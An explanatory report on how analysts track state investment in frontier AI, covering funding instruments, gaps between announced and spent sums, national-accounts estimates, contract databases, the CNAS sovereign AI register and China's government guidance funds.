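# Tracking state investment in frontier AI and its effects on safety

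## What counts as state investment in frontier AI?

State investment in AI is whatever a public body puts into the technology: money, equity, guarantees, computing time, land, power or staff time. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do most of that work, and private investors pay for most of it, but governments are becoming more involved. China's government has invested in AI for more than a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). In 2018 the European Union set a target of €20 billion a year in combined public and private AI investment, and in February 2025 it announced a target of €200 billion. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) describes this as a turn from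 regulating AI towards building it.

A policy counts as state investment in frontier AI if it puts public resources behind particular firms. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, finds that the Trump administration is reducing risk for companies that build data centres and power plants, opening new markets for American-aligned AI infrastructure, and acquiring shares in key suppliers. The risk-sharing and share purchases count as investment, but the trade diplomacy doesn't. Export controls and light regulation don't count either, although any of these three may matter more to a company than a grant would.

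### The instruments

| Instrument | What the state gives | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money that nobody repays | Research or a project it wanted, with progress reports |
| Procurement contract | Payment for goods or services | The goods or services, and a customer's influence |
| Tax credit | Revenue it would otherwise collect | More private spending of the kind the credit rewards |
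| Loan | Money for a fixed term | Repayment with interest, sometimes an option on shares |
| Guarantee | A promise to cover a lender's or investor's losses | Private finance, with no cash cost unless the losses come |
| Equity | Money, or softer terms on money already awarded | Shares, possible profit, sometimes votes |
| State-owned enterprise spending | The funds of a company or bank that it owns | Assets it controls, and a say in what the enterprise builds |
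| Computing time | Hours on public machines, or vouchers for private ones | Domestic research and domestic models |
| Land and power | Sites and electricity, cheaply or quickly | Data centres on its own soil |

Grants are the most common form of state support. *Financial Grants* (Angeles and Risse, 2026) found that 44% of more than 30,000 state interventions across all sectors were grants and 32% were loans. Grants also account for most US federal spending on AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts them at $15.9 billion of about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. The median grant was $304,000, which is the scale of a university project.

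Loans and guarantees are difficult to add to that total. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains that federal law requires officials to record a loan at its estimated lifetime cost in today's money, rather than at the sum lent. A loan of $1 billion might therefore enter the budget as a cost of $50 million, and trackers could count the same loan at either figure. The EU's InvestEU programme offers a budget guarantee instead of spending directly, and the European Investment Bank and other partners lend and invest with that backing. EU member states own the bank, which raises most of what it lends by selling bonds, so a good deal of its lending never passes through a government budget.

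Share purchases cause a different problem because they often come with grants or loans. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce gave the mining and magnet company USA Rare Earth $277 million in direct funding and received shares worth $277 million in return. It also lent the company $1.3 billion and received warrants (rights to buy shares later) worth about $302 million. Counting the grant and the shares as separate investments would count the same money twice. China's government guidance funds start with public money and draw in other capital, so a single fund mixes public and private money.

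Support in kind may have no stated price. The US government leases federal sites with rapid access to power for AI data centres, and in return asks developers to buy an "appropriate share" of American-made chips, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Investments in AI Infrastructure*. Canada has a fund that pays for time on private cloud machines. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists China's vouchers for subsidised computing, state-backed laboratories, talent incentives and local procurement.

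### From announcement to running machines

Public money passes through several stages before it buys anything, and the amount usually shrinks on the way. As an example with invented figures, suppose a government announces a programme of 10 billion for AI over five years.

| Stage | What happens | Billions left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A minister names the sum | 10.0 | |
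| New public money | Officials work out the state's own share | 6.0 | 3.0 hoped for from private partners, 1.0 moved from older programmes |
| Appropriation | The legislature grants authority to spend | 5.0 | 1.0 that the legislature refuses |
| Commitment | The ministry promises sums to chosen projects | 4.5 | 0.5 that finds no project and lapses |
| Obligation | Signed agreements bind the state to pay | 3.8 | 0.7 from withdrawn bids and a project that a new minister drops |
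| Outlay | The treasury pays | 2.4 | 1.4 still waiting on unmet milestones |
| In use | Machines run and staff draw salaries | 1.5 | 0.3 for administration, 0.6 in a building with no grid connection |

A newspaper could report 10 billion and an auditor 2.4 billion for the same investment, and both would be correct. Inconsistent use of the word "commitment" adds to the confusion. CBO defines an obligation as a "legally binding commitment", while press releases use "commitment" for almost any promise.

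Some announced totals include private money. Of the EU's €200 billion, €150 billion was a pledge by a group of companies and investors, which the European Commission offered to top up with €50 billion. Warso and Keseru give a more extreme example, the second European Tech Champions Initiative, a public fund that invests in other funds and includes AI in its scope. Its public backers have committed €1.25 billion, aim for €15 billion, and project up to €80 billion once outside investors join. The largest figure is 64 times the smallest. Announcements can also present old money as new. In 2018 the Commission planned to put at least €1 billion a year into AI from two EU programmes, and years later it announced the same figure, from the same programmes, as a new milestone.

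An appropriation does not guarantee that money will be spent. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) explains that Congress votes on the authority to enter into obligations, not on outlays. GAO's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) states explicitly that no cash is set aside in the Treasury for the agency. If the agency enters into no obligations within the period the law allows, the authority expires. Congress can also cancel it early, as it did in 2025 when it rescinded $9.4 billion across the whole government at the president's request.

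American chip subsidies are probably the best-documented example of how government money moves from appropriation to payment. They aren't frontier AI spending, though AI depends on chips. According to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress appropriated $39 billion for factories and equipment. The Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding by July 2026, and had paid out $13.1 billion as of April. Commerce normally pays companies when they complete milestones and can demand the money back if the whole project misses its final date.

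Intel no longer works under those terms. In August 2025 Commerce removed the company's remaining milestones, took 9.9% of its shares, and agreed to treat each project as complete once Intel had spent enough on eligible costs. Commerce also no longer requires progress reports on the old milestones. Intel has received $7.865 billion, about three-fifths of everything paid so far. Such a payment shows that the company incurred costs, but not whether a factory is producing chips.

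The research half of the same law went worse, and it shows that money promised in a signed agreement may never be spent. Congress appropriated $11 billion for research. Commerce signed agreements worth $7.4 billion with Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national research centre, but declared them void in August 2025 on the ground that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. Including other cancellations, the cancelled awards totalled $7.8 billion. By GAO's count, Commerce had spent $506.8 million on the research programmes, mostly on its own internal research. Closing down one cancelled award cost $64.1 million, while active awards to outside organisations had received $16.1 million.

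India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,371 crore rupees over five years (a crore is ten million). ThePrint reported that the government spent 19.24 crore in the first year, against a revised estimate of 173 crore. The ministry budgeted 2,000 crore for the second year and then cut the estimate to 800 crore, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). PRS Legislative Research, which analyses Indian budgets, gives an estimate of 1,000 crore for the third year. If the ministry spends the full estimates for the second and third years, it will have used about 18% of the approved sum in three of the five years.

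The same programme shows how easily the stages are confused. Takshashila puts the computing subsidy "disbursed" under the mission at over 1,100 crore. But the mission's first-year spending and its full revised estimate for the second year total only about 819 crore for all purposes. The larger figure is most likely the amount of subsidy awarded rather than the amount paid.

### Frontier development and everything else

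Even money that arrives mostly goes to something other than frontier models. The OECD and the European Commission estimated total AI investment in the EU at about €257 billion in 2023, using a deliberately broad definition that includes skills, data and equipment. *What gets measured gets managed* puts skills at 41% of the total and research and development at 13%. The estimate could include a course that teaches accountants to use a chatbot, or a hospital's new servers. Frontier development would be some fraction of the 13%, but the estimate doesn't separate it out.

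National programmes follow the same pattern. In 2024 the US health department and the National Science Foundation each supplied roughly 40% of federal AI grants, while the Defense Department accounted for 74% of spending through contracts and similar agreements. RAND describes Chinese policy as focused more on economic and industrial uses of AI, such as robotics and manufacturing, than on a race to artificial general intelligence. *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that India's government avoided announcing large investments in frontier models.

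India's spending is also hard to classify. More than 85% of that 1,100-crore computing subsidy went to home-grown generative models, which is clearly model development. But the subsidy is worth just over $100 million, about a thousandth of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in a single funding round. It would count as frontier investment if the test were the kind of work funded, but the definition given at the start uses the level of capability reached, so the subsidy falls outside it.

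The clearest public funding for frontier training is in Europe, though most of it is still only planned. In January 2026 the EU changed its supercomputing law to allow AI Gigafactories, which are sites with at least 100,000 advanced AI processors each for training frontier models. The EU may pay up to 17% of each site's capital cost and expects member states and private partners to pay the rest. Warso and Keseru caution that most of the numbers quoted for these sites are targets.

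Safety work gets an even smaller share. The personal site veda.ng calculates from a ministry's February 2026 answer to India's parliament that the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" strand gets about a fifth of the programme's 1% overhead line, or roughly 0.2% of the total.

### Spillovers

In economics, a spillover is an effect of a transaction on outsiders that the price doesn't reflect. If a public grant pays a university group to find a cheaper way of training models, and the group publishes its method, firms that paid nothing will use it too. Economists usually count that as a benefit and a reason for the grant.

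A safety-relevant spillover is an effect of an investment, beyond its direct purpose, that raises or lowers the risk of harm from AI. An effect that benefits the economy can also raise this risk. For example, a cheaper training method benefits the economy but may also help somebody build a dangerous model.

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a form of state investment that could harm safety. One purpose of such a stake would be to share the wealth from AI with the public. But the government would then profit when the share price rises at a company it also has to regulate, and officials might hesitate over a safety rule that costs the company money. This effect is only a possibility, as the deal is still under discussion, and nobody has measured it.

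Abu Dhabi's technology investor, MGX, buys shares in AI companies, including several rivals. When it joined a $65 billion funding round for Anthropic, MGX said the money would support safety and interpretability research, meaning work on how models produce their answers. The statement, reported in Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, does not specify an amount for that research. The round also pays for more computing capacity, so it could raise or lower risk overall.

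### Why follow the money?

Public budgets are useful to people worried about AI risk for several reasons. Large projects need legal authority and funds years before they produce a model, so budgets can reveal plans for new capability early. The Gigafactory law, for example, describes machines on a scale that Europe has yet to build. Public accounts can also show dependence, such as a laboratory that could not train its models without state computers. They show where a government has leverage, because it can use milestones, repayment clauses and voting shares to ask a developer for things, including safety measures. A budget with almost nothing for safety is also evidence about a government's priorities that a speech would not provide.

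All of this rests on two inferences. The first is that a state that spends more will get, or help its companies get, more capable models. That can fail if the money never arrives, if it pays for adopting AI rather than developing it, if managers waste it (RAND finds that China has allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently), or if it replaces private money that would have come anyway. Economists use the term "additionality" for the investment that would not have happened without the state's money.

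The other inference is from capability to risk. More capable models can do more damage, but how much they do depends on who controls them, what people use them for, what safeguards they have, and whether the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), which lets anyone download and alter them. Public money can change each of these conditions without making any model more capable, for example by paying for independent testing or attaching security requirements to a grant. A spending total is therefore weak evidence about risk until somebody has checked both inferences.

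## How do analysts estimate what governments spend on AI?

National accounts, the statistics countries use to calculate GDP, don't yet have a line for AI. AI spending is recorded under broader headings such as software, research and staff pay. Some analysts estimate how much of each heading is AI. Others search public databases for grants and contracts that mention AI, or keep a register of government projects. These methods measure different things, so averaging their results would not produce a better number.

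### Taking a share of the national accounts

The estimate of €257 billion for the EU in 2023 comes from Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, a working paper that the OECD prepared with the European Commission. Their method builds on one that the Joint Research Centre (2020), the Commission's research service, had published five years earlier. They first collected each country's total spending on ten items, such as software, research and development (R&D), and the pay of information and communications technology (ICT) specialists. They then multiplied each total by an AI intensity coefficient, which is the share of the item that they attribute to AI, and added up the results:

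AI investment = E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E₁₀a₁₀

*E* is a country's spending on an item, and *a* is the coefficient for that item. If a country spends €10 billion on software and the coefficient is 0.2, software adds €2 billion to the total.

The spending figures mostly come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and are fairly reliable. The coefficients are much less reliable because no survey measures what share of a company's software budget goes to AI. Fonteneau and colleagues therefore use proxies, mainly patents. If 15% of software patents concern AI, they assume that AI also accounts for about 15% of the value of software on the market and 15% of what buyers spend on software.

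| Category | Where the AI share comes from | Private, € billion | Public, € billion | Total, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills (pay of ICT specialists and university teachers, corporate training) | AI course places per ICT specialist; AI share of degree programmes; AI share of patents | 55.4 | 49.9 | 105.3 |
| Data and equipment (hardware, software, databases, telecoms) | AI patents divided by ICT patents | 83.5 | 11.9 | 95.4 |
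| R&D | Average of AI's share of patents and its share of scientific papers | 28.0 | 5.4 | 33.4 |
| Other intangible assets (brand, design, organisation) | AI share of patents | 21.1 | 1.9 | 22.9 |
| Total | | 188 | 69 | 257 |

Some of these proxies are very indirect. Fonteneau and colleagues had no count of AI specialists by country, so they used the number of places on university courses with AI content in 2020–21. They also had no count of all degree programmes, so they multiplied the number of universities in each country by 200, which they judged an adequate figure for the courses at each one.

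The choice of proxy can change an estimate severalfold. AI accounted for 2.5% of patents and 15.1% of scientific papers in Germany. The average of the two, 8.8%, gives an estimate of €10.8 billion for AI research in the country. Patents alone would give about €3 billion, and papers alone about €18.5 billion.

The results for small countries can be absurd. Lithuania's coefficient for data and equipment is 1.33, which implies that it spent more on AI software than on all software. This is possible because the method uses separate rules to identify AI patents and ICT patents, so a country can have more of the first than the second. Romania had no AI patents in the data, so seven of its ten items are zero. Almost all of its €3.8 billion is the pay of ICT specialists, 57% of whom the method classes as AI specialists. Slovenia scores zero on both patents and specialists, and its estimate is €69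 million, compared with €3.9 billion for Lithuania, a country of similar size.

Changes in patenting can also look like changes in spending. In the paper's series, investment in data and equipment fell in 2023, which the paper attributes largely to a fall in the share of AI patents.

Fonteneau and colleagues give a range of €220 billion to €294 billion around their central estimate, but it is probably too narrow. To get it, they multiplied each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries. AI's share of all patents has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so they varied this coefficient by only about 2% of its value, even though the share ranges from zero in Romania to 0.08 in Lithuania. Most of the published range comes from data and equipment, which they varied by 25%. The range also doesn't reflect uncertainty about whether spending follows patents at all.

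Their second calculation, which relies less on patents, is a better check. It put the EU total at €242 billion, only 6% lower, but France's figure fell from €44 billion to €37 billion and Romania's rose by 77%. The EU total is less sensitive than the figures for single countries, at least to this change.

### How much of it is public?

In the €257 billion estimate, 73% is attributed to the private sector and €69 billion to the public sector. The sectors are based on industry, not ownership. Public administration and defence, education, and health and social work count as public, and everything else counts as private. A private hospital's servers are therefore public investment, and a state-owned railway's servers are private. Research that a company pays for with a government grant also counts as private.

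For some countries, analysts have to guess the split between public and private spending. Germany had no separate figures for public spending on hardware and telecoms equipment, so analysts applied the average ratio of Austria and Sweden.

The pay estimate may have a larger problem. About €48.5 billion of the €69 billion is pay for ICT specialists, which would mean that public administration, schools and hospitals account for almost half of all pay for AI specialists in the EU. That looks too high, since most computer specialists work for companies. Fonteneau and colleagues calculate average pay separately for each sector, but they do not mention dividing the specialists between the sectors. If they applied the same headcount to both, the public total is much too large.

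They also count all of a specialist's working time as investment. National accountants count only the time spent creating software, and treat the rest as the cost of running the business.

Without skills and other intangible assets, the EU total halves:

| What the total includes | All investment, € billion | Public part, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| All four categories | 257.0 | 69 |
| Without skills | 151.7 | 19.2 |
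| Without skills and other intangible assets | 128.8 | 17.3 |
| R&D only | 33.4 | 5.4 |

The €128.8 billion is still a broad figure, because it includes telecoms equipment and ordinary business software. But it's the best for international comparison, since Fonteneau and colleagues found data on the same items for some other countries. They put the United States at €313.9 billion, the United Kingdom at €27.8 billion and Canada at €24.4 billion. The €5.4 billion, about 2% of the headline figure, is the better starting point for estimating what European public bodies spend on developing AI.

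### Why the Commission's earlier estimate was so much lower

AI Watch, the European Commission's AI monitoring service, had already used the two-step method for 2020. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, estimated total EU investment in AI in 2020 at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion. The newer figure, from only three years later, is 16 to 20 times as large.

Real growth explains a small part of this. Fonteneau and colleagues publish growth rates from 2019 to 2023 for R&D and for each kind of data and equipment. Their method gives €128.8 billion for these items in 2023, and working backwards from the growth rates gives about €70 billion in 2019, which implies growth of 84% in four years.

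AI Watch covered the same two categories, which made up 59% of the total in its higher scenario, or about €9.4 billion in 2020. The 2023 figure is almost 14 times that. If spending less than doubled over that period, changes in method and definition must account for the remaining factor of at least seven.

One such change is in the treatment of time. Evas and colleagues averaged their patent and publication coefficients for 2018 with those for 2000 in the lower scenario and 2010 in the higher one. Companies keep using technology for years after they buy it, which is a reason to include earlier years. But AI was a small field in 2000, and averaging lowers the coefficient, though by no more than half even if the earlier value was zero.

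Most of the remaining gap probably comes from a broader definition of AI. Fonteneau and colleagues count a patent if it is in a core AI class, such as machine learning, or if it is in a related class and has AI keywords in its title or abstract. They acknowledge that this definition may give higher estimates than usual.

The estimate for skills changed even more. AI Watch attributed about 21% of its total, or around €3.4 billion, to the pay of ICT specialists. The new figure is €101 billion, about 30 times as much. Almost all of the difference comes from how the two estimates define this spending. A change in the share of specialists who work on AI can't explain it, because the newer estimate takes that share from data for 2020–21, and the total pay of ICT specialists didn't rise thirtyfold in three years.

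Even AI Watch's own estimates changed between editions. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* report for 2019 put that year's investment at €7.9 billion to €9 billion. The growth figures in the next edition imply €10.6 billion to €12.5 billion for the same year, over a third more. R&D rose from 10% of the total in 2019, according to Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski (2021), to 30% in 2020, while the public share fell from 41% to 33%. Priorities don't usually change that fast, so revised data or methods are the more likely reason.

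AI Watch estimated that in 2020 the EU reached 64% to 80% of its target of €20 billion a year. The OECD's summary, *What gets measured gets managed*, compares the new estimate of €257 billion with the same target and describes the target as largely met. But the new estimate measures something much larger, so it can't show whether the EU has passed €20 billion on the older measure. The EU may well have done so, since Evas and colleagues expected more than €30 billion by 2025.

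### Counting grants and contracts

The alternative is to add up individual awards. Stanford HAI's AI Index does this with AI-related awards in public databases. Its total of about $20.4 billion for the United States from 2013 to 2024 comes from 22,364 grants, 3,347 contracts and 185 "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals that agencies often use for research and prototypes. More than a quarter of the money, $5.9 billion, was awarded in 2024.

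For Europe, Stanford HAI finds about $3.7 billion over the same years, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. This figure covers only contracts because Europe has no systematic data on grants. It therefore can't be compared directly with the American total, which is more than five times as large but is 78% grants. American contracts and other transaction agreements come to about $4.6 billion, not far above the European figure.

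The missing grants are probably large. Fonteneau and colleagues cite an estimate by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, that the EU allocated €10 billion to AI projects between 2014 and 2020. Eticas based this on data it scraped from EU funding sources. The estimate is well above Stanford HAI's total for Europe, even though it covers a shorter period and only EU-level money.

The American and European contract figures aren't directly comparable, so Stanford HAI reports them separately. American databases record obligations. European public bodies often buy through framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for purchases over several years, or through dynamic purchasing systems, which are open lists of approved suppliers. The published notices for these arrangements typically give the contract ceiling but not how much the buyers went on to order, and often not when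 they ordered it.

Suppose a group of hospitals signs a four-year framework agreement for AI software with a ceiling of €50 million, then orders €6 million worth. A European count would include €50 million, probably all in the year of signing. If American hospitals did the same, a count of obligations would include €6 million, spread over the years they placed the orders.

The American data also needs some cleaning, because an agency may sign a contract for general computing services and add AI work three years later. Stanford HAI therefore counts only the obligations made after AI first appears in the award. It also adjusts for early cancellations, where an agency takes back money it had obligated.

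### The $91.8 billion that agencies haven't spent

In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) reach much larger numbers for American contracts. Their analysis for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, covers every new federal contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description. They have done this analysis three times.

| Contracts taking effect | Number | Obligated | Potential value | Potential value per dollar obligated |
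|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | $1.40 |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | $6.80 |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | $12.80 |

A contract's potential value is the most an agency could spend under it. Most of the total potential value comes from contracts under which the agency prices each order separately, so the final cost depends on orders that haven't been placed yet. The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of the latest total. That is 98.9% of what agencies could spend if they used every contract in full, though Denford and colleagues call it 98.9% of "the federal AI spend". Agencies have obligated $7.2 billion, about a thirteenth of the total potential value.

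Specialists can make this mistake too. Fonteneau and colleagues cite the previous Brookings analysis as finding a $4.6 billion rise in spending on AI R&D. But that figure was the potential value of contracts of all kinds, and agencies had obligated only $675 million.

The two counts of obligations still differ. In the Brookings figures, Denford and colleagues find $7.2 billion over two and a half years, while Stanford HAI finds $4.6 billion over twelve years. This is partly because the Brookings figures run to March 2026 and include a period of very fast growth in military contracts, while Stanford HAI's stop at the end of 2024.

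Estimates also depend on which contracts and obligations analysts count. Denford and colleagues count the whole contract if "AI" appears in its description, even if AI is a small part of the work. Stanford HAI leaves out obligations made before the AI work. A keyword search can also miss relevant contracts, such as one for "machine learning" that never uses the term "AI". The published totals don't show how much of the gap comes from timing and how much from these rules.

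Denford and colleagues also leave out grants altogether, so the civilian agencies that award most of them hardly register in their data.

The top-down method gives a higher figure again. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate that the US invested about €90 billion in AI R&D in 2023, of which 26%, or about €23 billion, was public. Stanford HAI's awards for 2023 total $4.9 billion, roughly a fifth as much, even though they include contracts unrelated to research. Some of the difference is real spending that doesn't pass through federal awards, such as research that universities fund themselves. Some comes from the coefficient, which attributes a share of all research to AI in proportion to patents and papers. The awards are the better measure of what the federal government has agreed to pay for.

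### Keeping a register of projects

A third approach is to list projects instead of adding up money. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, does this for "sovereign AI", meaning government efforts to build AI capability at home and depend less on foreign suppliers. Under the rules of CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project must pass three tests:

- The government must give material support. That takes both a document, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and a contribution, such as money, land, tax credits or computing time. A minister's endorsement isn't enough.
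- The project must have an explicit aim of treating domestic AI as a strategic asset, for the sake of security, the economy, or national language and culture.
- It must involve substantial work on computing infrastructure, models or datasets.

For projects with a published budget, CNAS counts a public contribution as "substantial" if it is at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. CNAS set these minimums low so that the index would not leave out poorer countries.

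Many governments don't publish budgets for individual projects. In those cases, CNAS instead looks for a documented route by which public money or computing time reaches the project, and for signs of scale such as the number of chips or the size of the model. CNAS acknowledges that this standard is looser, but argues that a single rule would exclude countries for being secretive rather than inactive.

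A South Korean model called A.X K1 entered the register this way. The government gave grants of undisclosed size to a group of companies led by SK Telecom, and SK Telecom bought the chips itself. The entry is good evidence that South Korea backs a large national model, but it doesn't show how much the state paid.

CNAS's register excludes the United States and China, which CNAS may add later, and projects from before December 2022 unless they have since received new investment for AI. It also excludes ordinary purchases of commercial AI services, such as a ministry's chatbot subscription, and research grants that don't build a national capability. So it omits most of what Stanford HAI counts. Even if it covered the United States, it would exclude a typical American university grant.

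The latest count is 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments added 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. India has the most, with 11, while 40% of the countries have only one. Infrastructure makes up 59% of all projects, models 32% and data 9%, though CNAS counts some projects under more than one heading. (These are programmes, so the numbers differ from counts of public computing clusters.)

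The money is far more concentrated than the projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment to the United Arab Emirates and Japan. A government cloud in Abu Dhabi that runs on Oracle's systems has a budget of $3.54 billion, almost as much as all the European contracts that Stanford HAI found over twelve years. It counts as one entry, but so does a computing project at the University of Cape Town with about $4.2 million.

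The spending totals are the weakest part of the CNAS index. CNAS warns that they mix plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the original documents often don't distinguish between them. Countries that publish large budgets will also look like bigger investors than countries that keep theirs private. The index works better as a record of what each government is building and when it started.

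It also doesn't measure frontier AI. About 40% of the model projects train a model from scratch, and CNAS judges that all of those models lag far behind the best. Around two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion.

### What the methods leave out

Each method has gaps in different places. The table covers four kinds of public support that are especially hard to see.

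| | Share of national accounts | Counts of awards | CNAS register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified budgets | Totals may include some military spending, but the AI share comes from public patents and papers | Secret contracts don't appear in public databases | Projects need a public document |
| Tax relief | The spending appears as private, with no sign of the state's part | Absent, because nobody makes an award | Included if a tax credit supports a particular project |
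| State-owned firms | Mostly on the private side | Only the grants and contracts they receive | Included if they invest in a project that passes the tests |
| Cloud purchases | Largely absent, because renting computers is a running cost | Included only if the record mentions AI | Routine purchases excluded |

Adding the methods' totals together would count some spending more than once and still miss tax relief and secret contracts. If a health ministry buys an AI supercomputer, for example, the machine appears in the national accounts as hardware, in a procurement database as a contract and in the CNAS register as a project.

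The gaps also distort comparisons between countries. A government that supports AI through research grants looks active in an American-style count of awards but is almost absent from the CNAS register. A country whose government invests through state-owned companies could appear to have a thriving private sector. Researchers have applied a version of the two-step method to public R&D in China, where state companies and funds matter a great deal, but Fonteneau and colleagues have not yet extended their own estimates to China.

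The top-down estimate also leaves out investment in energy. Fonteneau and colleagues excluded it partly because they would have needed another layer of estimates to work out how much of a power station or grid connection serves AI. This omission is growing because some governments now support data centres by offering them power.

### The 2025 System of National Accounts

Better official figures are coming, but slowly. Statistical offices measure economies using an international standard called the System of National Accounts. The 2008 version, which applied to the years in these estimates, has no category for AI. In March 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version that recognises AI as an asset for the first time.

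Fonteneau and colleagues set out the guidance behind the change. AI systems would get their own line within computer software, under a common definition. Data would become a separate asset, so the cost of preparing a training dataset would count as investment in data rather than in AI. Payments for any regular supply of outside data that a system needs would count as running costs.

With this, statistical offices would no longer need to infer spending on AI software from patents, and a figure for Lithuania would be roughly comparable with one for Germany. But the new line will cover much less than the €257 billion figure, because it excludes chips, data centres, training courses and company reorganisation. Statistical offices will also value AI that a company builds for itself mainly at cost plus a mark-up, which Fonteneau and colleagues expect to give conservative figures. A model that cost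 €100 million to develop might be worth far more.

They expect the first national estimates by 2029 or 2030, and tentative ones earlier from the most advanced statistical offices. Until then, analysts will have to keep using the methods above.

The new accounts will also not be enough to determine how much governments spend on AI, because national accounts record an asset under its owner. If a ministry gives a company a grant to train a model and the company keeps the model, the accounts will record the model as a private-sector asset, and analysts will still have to find the grant to trace the public money.

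## How much money do China's state funds put into AI?

Much of the public money behind Chinese AI companies reaches them when investment funds buy their shares, often after the money has passed through two or three funds. This makes it harder to trace than a grant, and nobody has published a reliable total. The largest available figure is more than 10 trillion yuan, the combined target of government funds for all sectors. The smallest is about 2.4 billion yuan (roughly $350 million), the disclosed part of what the main national AI fund has invested directly.

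### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund begins with a public agency, such as a ministry, a province or a city. The agency picks a purpose, such as supporting chipmakers or attracting startups to the city, and sets a target size. It usually supplies 20% to 30% of the target from its budget, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The agency then seeks the rest from other investors.

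Those investors become limited partners, who put in money and share the gains and losses. A general partner, which may be a professional venture capital firm or a government-owned company, chooses the investments and runs the fund. In either case, officials often keep some influence over investments. In a 2019 survey, government finance or asset-supervision departments had final approval over investments at 29% of funds.

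Chinese documents call the other investors' money "social capital". Much of it comes from state-owned companies and banks, though foreign readers often take the term to mean private money. In four Shandong provincial funds, for example, the government and its companies supplied 80.5% of the capital. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors provided over 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021.

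The sponsor can attract investors by giving up some of its own return or by agreeing to absorb their losses. The size of the fund doesn't reflect a guarantee against losses.

Many guidance funds are parent funds, which invest in smaller sub-funds that then buy shares in companies. Wei, Ang and Jia describe one such chain in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*. In 2015 the central government created a parent fund for emerging industries with a target of 40 billion yuan. One of its main sub-funds raised about 18 billion yuan from the finance ministry, the Postal Savings Bank and others, and put 4.5 billion of that into sub-funds of its own. The companies it backed include a Hangzhou designer of chips and AI products.

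### Why local governments like these funds

Local governments used to attract companies with subsidies. A 2014 change to China's budget law made it harder to fund these subsidies with off-budget borrowing, and a further order stopped local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. But officials still needed economic growth to win promotion. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) found that the cities that had relied most on subsidies moved furthest into government venture capital. Each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate led to about 0.4% more government venture capital investment after the change.

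A city that pays into a fund usually wants jobs and factories in return, so it requires the fund to invest part of its money locally. A consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many had to invest 50% locally and some 40%, down from the 70% that was common a few years before. Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, see these rules as a way to spread innovation across the country while the central government keeps control. But a city may not have enough good companies to invest in. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cited a research firm's finding that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. Some managers responded to the shortage by backing projects that barely met their fund's rules.

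Officials have good reasons to announce a large fund and then spend cautiously. Most local leaders move on after a few years, and a big target shows their superiors that they support national priorities. A private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that successors tend to neglect an existing fund and start a new one they can take credit for. But an official whose fund loses money risks being accused of mismanaging state assets.

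Return targets also make the funds cautious. A fund that must earn a few percent a year has little reason to back a startup that will probably fail, even if supporting startups is its official purpose. Luong and colleagues cite figures from 2018 in which about 6% of guidance fund investments went to companies at the earliest stage and 74% to companies that were expanding or mature.

### Counting the same yuan twice

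A sub-fund's size includes the money its parent fund invested, so adding the sizes of both funds counts that money twice. In January 2026, a Shanghai parent fund added 17 sub-funds and invested 4.71 billion yuan in them, according to *Shanghai's FoF Gets New Investment With 17 Sub-Funds* (Wang, 2026). Money from other investors should bring the sub-funds' total size to 23 billion yuan.

| What is counted | Billion yuan |
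|---|---|
| The parent fund's contribution | 4.71 |
| Expected contributions from other investors | 18.29 |
| Expected size of the 17 sub-funds | 23.00 |
| Parent contribution and sub-funds added together | 27.71 |

The last figure is wrong because it includes the 4.71 billion twice. The error grows with every layer. Suppose that a district government's fund supplies 3 billion of the 18.29 billion. A list that also included the district fund's contribution would reach 30.71 billion, but the sub-funds would still have only 23 billion to invest. To correct a list like this, an analyst has to subtract all the money that the funds have put into one another:

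money available for companies = sum of all fund sizes − money that funds on the list hold in other funds on the list

This is difficult because it requires the investor list of every fund. It's easier to count only publicly disclosed purchases of company shares.

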